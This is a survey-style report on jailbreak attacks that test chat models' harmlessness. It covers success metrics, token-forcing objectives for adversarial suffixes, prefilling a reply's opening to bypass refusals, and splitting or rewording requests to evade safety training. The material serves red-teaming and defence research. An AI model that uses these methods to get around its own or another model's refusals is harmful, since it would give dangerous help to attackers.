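# Attacks That Test the Harmlessness of Language Models: Methods and Validation

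## Chat models, harmlessness training and the attacker's task

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Developers also train it to refuse requests for dangerous help and to avoid abusive language, a disposition researchers call harmlessness. Since late 2022, users have looked for ways around that training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what the training should prevent. Researchers also build jailbreaks, to test whether a particular model, called the target model, stays harmless under attack. Interpreting such a test takes some knowledge of how a chat model produces a reply, what harmlessness training changes, and which parts of the input an attacker can control.

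### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, the model computes the probability p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) that each vocabulary entry is the next token. Software picks one entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks an end marker.

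A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws at random from the model's probabilities. At any other temperature τ above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same input yields the same reply each time.

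Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that chat models continue a token sequence just as other language models do. A chat template makes the sequence look like a dialogue by putting control tokens around each message to mark who wrote it. For most models, it also adds a few control tokens after the user's last message to open the assistant's turn. Without this opening, a model may continue writing the user's message.

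The chat template limits what an attacker can control. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, write the full input as P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post, where the bars mean "followed by". The attacker chooses X but cannot change the earlier conversation in P_pre or the fixed tokens in P_post. The attack would be much easier if the attacker controlled the text immediately before the reply, but the fixed tokens come between X and the reply. These tokens also matter for refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states at the tokens opening the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless content far more clearly than the states at ordinary reply tokens do, a pattern it found in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models.

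### Toxic output before harmlessness training

Pretraining, or training on web text, teaches a model fluent language and whatever abuse the text contains. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) ran what they believed to be the first search for inputs that provoke such language from a dialogue model. They wrote 1,000 insults, threats and rude refusals to help, and used an algorithm to search for an input that would make each one likely. The models were small by present standards. One set was trained on technical-support chats and another on recorded telephone conversations, and both datasets were mostly polite.

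Under greedy decoding, the search found no input that produced any sentence on the list in either set, but it found many under a looser criterion. He and Glass counted a hit when the model gave the words of the target sentence, on average, at least as high a probability as the words of real replies in the test data. Even with the search restricted to inputs that resembled plausible user text, about 49% of the list met this standard for the support-chat models and about 19% for the telephone models. But the standard is weak. On the support chats it was about 2% per word, so a four-word insult that barely qualified, plus its end marker, would appear about three times in a billion samples. The result shows that the models did not assign abuse a lower probability than courtesy, but not that users would often have met it. He and Glass attributed the result to training, which teaches a model "what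 to say" but never "what not to say".

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined how often users would encounter toxic text from language models. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. Five models each wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each continuation for toxicity. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones, and the other four models had similar results. With 25 continuations per prompt, even a low rate of toxic output can produce a figure as high as 50%, because a prompt that yields toxic text 2.7% of the time has an even chance of doing so at least once. The classifier is also imprecise. In a check on 100 machine-written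 texts, it agreed with the researchers' own judgements 80% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues tried several remedies on the smaller GPT-2, but none fully solved the problem. Further pretraining on non-toxic text cut the share for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%.

### Training a model to refuse

To remedy this, developers settled on training models on human judgements of whole replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps.

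1. Contractors wrote good replies to a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on these examples. This step is a form of instruction tuning.
2. Contractors ranked several model replies to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which reply they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its replies earned higher scores from the reward model.

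Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A ranking marks some replies as worse than others, which is the information He and Glass found missing. The effect on toxicity was modest at first. The resulting InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, and only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic made harmlessness a separate training goal. They had crowdworkers try to provoke the model into assisting with harmful aims or using toxic language, and at each turn pick the more harmful of two replies. Other crowdworkers held ordinary conversations and picked the more helpful reply. The two goals conflicted, and a preference model trained mainly on one kind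 of data did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture produced assistants that were helpful in ordinary use and politely declined harmful requests, and crowdworkers found them much harder to provoke than assistants trained for helpfulness alone. Attacks were therefore part of harmlessness training from the start, although they came from people typing into a chat window. The laboratory's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started with a purely helpful assistant and trained it to be harmless using feedback from an AI model. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), developers now combine instruction tuning with RLHF or with direct preference optimization, a related method that trains directly on the comparisons.

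Refusal learned in this way depends mostly on the beginning of the reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites Qi and colleagues, who compared models before and after safety training and found that their next-token probabilities differ sharply over the first few reply tokens and much less after that. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that once a reply has opened as a refusal, the rest of the refusal follows easily, so the model learns little from the training examples at those later positions. A reply that gets past its opening without refusing may therefore go on to comply.

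### Jailbreaks of chat assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users immediately began sharing jailbreaks for it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts, shared up to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks from 803 accounts, 28 of which kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens, and relied on tactics such as deception and invented scenarios.

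Shen and colleagues then put questions from 13 forbidden categories to six models. Models trained with RLHF mostly resisted the plain questions, but the five most effective jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The categories came from OpenAI's usage policy, and the models answered most readily on political lobbying and legal opinion, which most people would not call dangerous. A ChatGPT update in November 2023 reduced the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate on the updated model from 48% to 86%.

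Models have since improved unevenly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports tests of 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all reason before they answer. The study also warns about services that let users write the first words of the assistant's reply, which is consistent with refusal being concentrated in those words.

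### What counts as success

Anecdotes about jailbreaks are hard to compare without a definition. Carlini and colleagues supply one. Let Gen(X) be the model's reply to input X, and let isToxic be a function that returns true or false for any text. At temperature 0, X is a successful attack if isToxic(Gen(X)) is true. If the software samples at random, X succeeds if

Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))] > ε

for a stated probability ε. Their own experiments used temperature 0, and their isToxic merely checked whether the reply contained a chosen toxic word.

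A harmless example shows why the choice of ε matters. Suppose isToxic returns true when a reply contains the word "teapot", and X is a question about bicycles with some extra text added. If 2% of sampled replies mention a teapot, X succeeds at ε = 0.01 and fails at ε = 0.05. At temperature 0, X probably fails at both values, because the most likely reply probably doesn't mention a teapot. But when replies are sampled, a user who asks 25 times has about a 40% chance of seeing a teapot mentioned. The right ε depends on how the model is used. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be very problematic for applications. For instructions that could lead to mass casualties, a tolerable ε would be far smaller.

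The function isToxic evaluates only the reply, which is enough for swearwords but not for requests for dangerous help, where a reply can be alarming and still fail to answer. *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), therefore starts with a base request, a plain harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms it into a jailbreak prompt, and the model replies to that prompt. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) then decides whether the reply fulfils the base request. The judge never sees the jailbreak prompt, because the transformation may have made the intent unrecognisable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base requests for which the judge records a success within a stated number of attempts.

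### Who attacks, and with what access

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attackers. The first is a malicious user, who types the attack and wants the forbidden output, and so doesn't need to hide anything. The second is a malicious third party, who tries to hijack an honest user's assistant by planting text in material it will process, such as an incoming email, which is called prompt injection.

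People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the terms "direct prompting" and "indirect prompt injection". Tests of harmlessness concern the malicious user, as does the rest of this report.

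Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output probabilities. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read replies. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and places gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by building an attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and then trying it on the closed one. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or request other than the one it was built for.

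### Why researchers attack, and what a failed attack proves

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for running attacks. One is to find out how well a system would withstand real adversaries, such as people who try to slip malware past a detector. The other is to learn how the system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone would exploit it. Their example is a self-driving car's response to the worst possible scene.

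The two purposes call for different attacks. An attack that imitates real adversaries should stay within their access and budget and follow their habits. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected are a fair record of those habits in 2023. A worst-case test doesn't have these limits, so it can use the model's weights, run for days and produce a string of tokens that no person would type. NIST justifies white-box attacks, despite their very strong assumptions, as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

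For either purpose, a successful attack shows that a harmful input exists, provided the judge was right. A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak to find an input that would break it. How likely each explanation is depends on the attack's strength, which is the probability that it finds a harmful input when one exists. Suppose a tester initially considers a model equally likely to be robust or breakable. The probability that it is robust rises to 91% after a failed attack of strength 0.9, but only to 53% after a failed attack of strength 0.1.

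Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks available in early 2023, which used gradients to choose tokens, almost always failed against Vicuna, an open chat model whose tuning discouraged toxic output. The same attacks also failed on most of a set of problems that brute-force search had already solved, so their failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that the model was robust.

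## Differences from attacks on accuracy

Researchers attacked classifiers to make them give wrong answers long before they attacked chat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes how the field at first treated jailbreaks as a version of this older problem and tried to repeat its successes. But the two kinds of attack differ in what counts as success, what the attacker may change and how a tester checks the result.

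### How an attack on accuracy works

A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels correctly and makes a small change that should not change the correct label. If the classifier then gives the altered input a different label, the attack has succeeded. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

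For images, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the condition as follows. The classifier computes a score gₖ(z) for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Given an image x with correct class c, an altered image z is adversarial if

arg maxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between the images and ε is the limit on the change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. This means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than 8.

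The most popular white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a quantity L that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, then repeats the step

xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + η∇L(xₙ)).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to move each colour value, η sets the size of the step, and P moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. For example, if a value starts at 100, the limit is 108 and each step adds 3, the third step would bring the value to 109, so P sets it to 108. One choice for L is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so the attacker can always use it to measure how far the attack is from succeeding.

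An attacker cannot change words in such small steps. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms instead. It uses the classifier's labels and confidence scores but not its weights.

1. Delete each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the deletion affects the classifier's prediction.
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning close enough to the original, according to a separate model that scores similarity.
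3. If any of these flips the label, use the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and move on to the next word.

The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. It changed 16.7% of the words on average, or about three words in a typical 20-word review. Without the similarity requirement, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the attack then made changes such as replacing "expressive" with "diction".

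An altered review is a fair test only if people would still give it the original label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 reviews and their altered versions, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. The altered reviews came from an attack on a classifier simpler than BERT.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a stricter check to 14 text attacks, including TextFooler. It kept a sentence with altered words only if the sentence also fooled two other models, if the attack had changed no more than 15% of its words, and if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label. TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.38% to 8.97%. The abstract attributes losses of this size to changed meanings and confused annotators, but the paper's breakdown shows that, across the attacks, automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them.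 Annotators then rejected 50–70% of the rest, far more than the 8% disagreement that Jin and colleagues found, perhaps because a sentence that fools three models is more likely to have changed in meaning.

### A film review and a secret recipe

TextFooler altered a movie review that read: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's label from negative to positive, even though any reader would still call the review negative.

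As a harmless example, suppose a bakery trains a chat assistant to keep its biscuit recipe secret. The assistant refuses when a user asks for the recipe, but lists the ingredients and quantities when the user rewords the request. An experiment with this attack would record something different from an experiment with an attack on accuracy.

| | Film review | Secret recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A review that the classifier labels correctly | A base request that the assistant refuses |
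| Size of the change | Share of words changed; similarity to the original | No limit, so often not recorded |
| Output | A label and a confidence score | The full text of every reply |
| Test of success | Does the label differ from the correct one? | Does a judge find that the reply gives the recipe? |
| Effort | Number of queries to the classifier | Number of queries, and of replies sampled per prompt |
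| Overall result | Accuracy before and after the attack | Attack success rate for a stated number of attempts |
| Human check | Do people still give the review its original label? | Do people agree with the judge? |

### Where the two attacks differ

An attack on accuracy needs a limit on how much the attacker changes the input, because the correct answer depends on it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. The assistant, by contrast, should withhold the recipe whatever the user types, so the attacker can use role play, a string of nonsense or a very long message. Some attackers even retrain the model, which would be pointless against accuracy because anyone can train a classifier to be wrong. But a user who pastes in the recipe and asks the assistant to repeat it learns nothing, even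 though the reply contains the recipe. Rando and colleagues note that the field has no clear standard for excluding such trivial attacks.

The attacks also differ in how many outputs would satisfy the attacker. A sentiment classifier with two labels has only one wrong answer for each review. A chat model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and many of them would contain the recipe the attacker wants, whether as a list, in verse or in French. No simple margin measures how close the assistant is to producing one of them, so attackers often optimise a surrogate objective, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help.

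This variety makes success harder to check. A program can compare two labels, but a person or an automated judge has to read a reply to tell the bakery's recipe from a refusal that mentions flour or a recipe for a different biscuit. Automated judges often get this wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they were, on average, only slightly better than chance on replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful.

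Severity also matters more in attacks on harmlessness. The film-review experiment counts each flipped label as one error, but a reply that names one ingredient does less damage than one that gives the whole recipe. For this reason, the annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. Rare failures matter more too. A classifier that mislabels one attacked review in a hundred is doing well, but the bakery's recipe is no longer secret after one complete disclosure.

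Finally, an assistant can disclose only information it has or can work out, whereas a classifier can always give a wrong label. If the bakery's assistant never learned the recipe, an attacker who gets past the refusal will receive an invented one, and a judge that checks only for compliance will report a leak. Rando and colleagues describe the same limit for dangerous capabilities: a model without the necessary knowledge cannot help, however cleverly the attacker asks. The limit rarely applies to abusive language, which almost any model trained on web text can produce.

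### One kind of robustness without the other

Because the goals differ, a model can resist one kind of attack and fail under the other. A general definition of robustness makes this clear. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define it through the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

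δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all permitted alterations x′ of x.

For a classifier, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the original label was right, a δ* of 0 therefore means that no permitted change to the input can produce an error. For a chat model, a δ* of 0 does not imply harmlessness. An assistant that gives the recipe to everyone who asks has a δ* of 0, because rewording the request makes no difference. A harmless but useless assistant that answers every message with the same refusal also has a δ* of 0.

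Schwinn and colleagues give a real example of this confusion. Some benchmarks record a security failure when an attacked model reproduces copyrighted text. But some models do this without any attack because their developers never trained them not to. The score therefore reflects the developer's policy as well as the model's resistance to attack.

An assistant could also withhold the recipe however the request is worded and still misjudge a film review after a change of synonym, because harmlessness training gives it practice at refusing, not at labelling reworded text consistently. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the stronger of two text attacks, with its tokens placed after the user's question, made LLaMA produce the chosen toxic words 61% of the time and Vicuna, a further-tuned version of LLaMA, 8% of the time. That gap is little evidence of how either model would handle altered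 film reviews. A tester who cares about both kinds of robustness has to test each one, since how far they diverge in practice has to be measured.

### A standard attack for images

Weak attacks were also a problem in research on images. PGD has settings that the tester must choose, and poor choices make a fragile classifier look robust. Croce and Hein identified a fixed step size and the usual choice of L, cross-entropy, as two common causes of failure. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when the classifier is very confident. They demonstrated this gradient problem on a published CIFAR-10 model. PGD had little success against the model until they divided all its scores by a constant. The division changed none of the model's decisions, so its apparent robustness had come from the scale of its scores.

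Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss L that rescaling the logits does not affect. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they found lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

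*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this test. It reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, with the same limit on changes to the images for every entry in a category. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger one might cause more errors. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, flag results that look unreliable and accept lower figures from outside testers who find a better attack.

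To keep the test reliable, they also exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for every input. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

With a common test, researchers can track progress. In March 2021, the leading model in the CIFAR-10 table at the 8/255 limit had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 186 RobustBench models across four categories, reports a best figure of 75.28% at the same limit. That model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier, so researchers can also see how much accuracy the defence gives up. No single figure measures how much usefulness a chat model loses to a defence. A developer can make a chat model safe by having it refuse everything, and the usefulness lost to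 a milder defence depends on what people want from the model.

### Why chat models have no equivalent

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that jailbreak research still has no counterpart to AutoAttack. The conditions RobustBench imposed help explain why. AutoAttack relies on a classifier with open weights, informative gradients and a fixed output for each image. The most capable chat models are mostly closed, usually sample their replies at random, and often run behind separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Their providers also update them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

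Automated search works less well on text than on images, even with full access to the model. Nasr and colleagues note that algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, broke image defences far more effectively than any person could. With language models, skilled people still routinely beat the algorithms. A convincing test also needs an attack adapted to the particular defence, which is hard to package as a program that anyone can run unchanged.

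Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the image. An unlimited attack can always succeed by substituting a different picture, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not work for chat models, because even unrestricted attacks on them can fail unless people put in considerable work.

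### Is harmlessness a well-defined problem?

In February 2025, two groups independently published papers on what these difficulties mean for the field. Rando and colleagues were the more pessimistic. Researchers had spent a decade studying attacks that make small changes to images and had still not solved the problem, even though it has a clear goal and a clear limit. Attacks on chat models have neither, and they are also harder to search for and to score. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

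They considered the objection that harmlessness might be the easier problem, since a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole when it is there and never see it in a picture of a cat. They answered that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent questions. For example, the bakery's assistant might refuse to give the recipe but answer separate questions about the flour, the butter and the oven. They also accepted that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but saw very little improvement against the strongest attacks.

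Schwinn and colleagues agreed with much of this diagnosis and proposed working on smaller problems that researchers can measure. They suggested testing for narrow behaviour that is easy to detect, such as the use of slurs, or scoring an attack directly on the quantity it optimises, without a judge. They also suggested training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so if the attack doesn't find one, the attack is at fault. Rando and colleagues also favoured formal sub-problems for research aimed at scientific understanding, though they saw value in less formal demonstrations when the danger is real and immediate.

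The main objection to smaller problems, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that success on them may not carry over to real use. Image classifiers that withstand tiny pixel changes can still fail when the colours shift. With chat models, people discovered that putting a request in the past tense, or asking more politely, could get past the refusals of most leading models of the time. Automated attacks had missed this. Schwinn and colleagues also note that defenders have an advantage with text that they lacked with images, because a filter can examine the meaning of both the request and the reply.

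Whether hidden triggers are a good test of jailbreak methods depends on why automated attacks are weak. Schwinn and colleagues assume that the main cause is poor search algorithms, in which case a better method for finding hidden triggers should also find more jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues emphasise that many successful attacks work through meaning, using personas, long conversations and persuasion. A hidden trigger could be an arbitrary string that no persuasion would reveal, so a benchmark built on such triggers might reward a skill that the best human attackers do not use.

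## The objective an attack optimises

An automated attack tries many inputs and keeps the better ones, so it needs a score that ranks failed inputs by how close they came to success. A chat model has no simple equivalent of a classifier's margin. The natural objective is the judge's verdict on the reply, which Carlini and colleagues write as isToxic(Gen(X)), but attackers can rarely optimise it directly.

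Tokens, unlike colour values, can't change in small steps, which makes every objective harder to optimise. Carlini and colleagues consider this difficulty fundamental to language models, and search methods have to work around it.

The other obstacles come from the reply. A judge needs a finished text, and a 100-token reply takes 100 passes through the model. To get a gradient, the attacker would have to trace the input's effect back through all 100 passes, and choosing a discrete token at each step blocks the gradient anyway. When replies are sampled randomly, a single verdict is also weak evidence, since an input that draws out a secret recipe 2% of the time needs 50 replies on average to do so once. The attacker cannot simply specify the desired reply, because many different texts would count as success. A verdict of "not harmful" also does not distinguish a firm refusal from one that the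 model almost didn't give.

### Forcing the first words of the reply

Carlini and colleagues avoided the difficulties with the reply by targeting only its beginning. Their surrogate objective requires the first few tokens to match a chosen string, which in their experiments was one to three tokens of toxic text. They found that a model whose reply began with harmful text continued in the same way without further help from the attacker.

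*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to requests for dangerous help. The attack's target is a reply that opens by agreeing to the request and repeating it. For the bakery's assistant, that opening might be "Sure, here is the biscuit recipe".

They considered a longer target and a shorter one. A complete answer would restrict the attack to one of many possible texts, perhaps one the model would be unlikely to write. It would also fit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many. A target of just "Sure" is too general. The search could reach it with a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke, which the model would agree to tell. Repeating the request in the target requires the model to agree to that request.

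The loss that the attack minimises follows from how a model assigns probability to text. Let x be the full input, including the attacker's added tokens, and let t₁, …, tₘ be the target opening. The probability that the reply starts with the target is the product

p(t₁, …, tₘ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes lower values better for the attacker. The result is the token-forcing loss:

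L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the target is the three tokens "The recipe is", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.693 + 1.609 + 2.303 ≈ 4.61, and the chance of the full opening is 1%. If the attacker finds an input that raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32 and the chance rises to 73%. Once the loss is below 0.69, the chance of the full opening is above one half, so every target token must have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding is certain to produce the opening.

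This loss takes little compute because the attacker already knows the target, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. A single pass over the input with the target appended gives the probability of every target token. The loss also changes smoothly with those probabilities, so it can show progress long before any reply changes. Doubling the least likely token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the first token's from 0.5 to 1.

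In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) still define the search for an adversarial suffix by this loss. They note variants that add a penalty for unnatural text, since suffixes found with the plain loss tend to look like gibberish.

### Why the opening matters

The opening of a reply is a useful target for an attack only if the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how far this holds, using 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 as the judge. Refusals were highly standardised, and Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

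Qi and colleagues then took the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, and wrote the first words of its replies themselves, a technique called prefilling. Without prefilling, the model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the prompts. When its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the share for the base version of Google's Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from web text that an apology doesn't lead into a set of instructions, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making apologies more likely.

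Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case. Let h be a harmful answer with first token h₁. Its probability is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second factor remains 1. The model then looks safe until something supplies h₁. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only replies the model produces, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start.

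To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They wrote 256 training examples in which a refusal followed either the request itself or up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. They then prefilled the first tokens of harmful answers in the original and fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of replies that continued harmfully.

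| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After practice at recovering | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Five tokens were enough to undo much of the original training, and a little further training repaired most of the damage. The retrained model also resisted suffixes optimised with the token-forcing loss better than before, but this improvement was smaller, with the attack's success rate on the 330 instructions falling from 36.5% to 18.4%. Shallow training therefore explains much of why these attacks work, though probably not all of it.

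Later work has extended the effect of training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests that models already have the knowledge they need to detect harm partway through a reply. Researchers found a signal of harm at the tokens that open an assistant's turn. The signal also appeared when they inserted those tokens into the middle of a harmful reply, and it became clearer as the reply grew longer.

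Some leading models still have the weakness. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers began the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

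Prefilling requires control over the reply, which a user typing into an ordinary chat window doesn't have. The Kimi result shows how much an attacker would gain from finding a user message that makes the model produce that opening on its own, but it doesn't show that such a message exists. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the search and write the opening directly.

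### Where the substitute fails

A low token-forcing loss guarantees only the opening of a response. After "Sure, here is the biscuit recipe", the assistant might say that it can't share the recipe, drift into the history of biscuits, or repeat the word "butter" until it reaches its length limit. The loss would be the same in each case as if the recipe had followed.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report an example from Gemma 1.1 7B in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The search found a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely, which was nearly a complete success as measured by the loss. The model began with the target opening but finished the reply harmlessly, in a tone the researchers describe as almost mocking.

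The loss can also be high when an attack succeeds. For example, the assistant may give the recipe, listing the flour, butter and sugar, without first saying "Sure". Geisler and colleagues even found replies in which the assistant refused in the first sentences and then answered the request.

A fixed opening can also be unnatural for a particular model. If a model has a terse style and rarely begins with "Sure", the search has to overcome that style as well as the model's refusal. AdvPrefix addresses this by choosing openings for each model that the model is fairly likely to produce and that lead to harmful answers when prefilled. Geisler and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful text. Attacks succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual opening and 14% with AdvPrefix.

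Geisler and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. Token forcing isn't consistent, so even a perfect search could drive the loss to zero without getting a harmful answer. A developer could also train a model never to use the popular openings. The standard attack would then fail even if the model still gave harmful answers that began in other ways, so a tester couldn't conclude from the failure that the model is harmless.

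### Optimising the judge's score

The alternative is to return to the original goal and make it something a search can use. Suppose a judge gives each reply y a score r(y) between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The attacker looks for the input x with the highest expected score,

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible replies y.

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, J(x) is the probability that a sampled reply is harmful.

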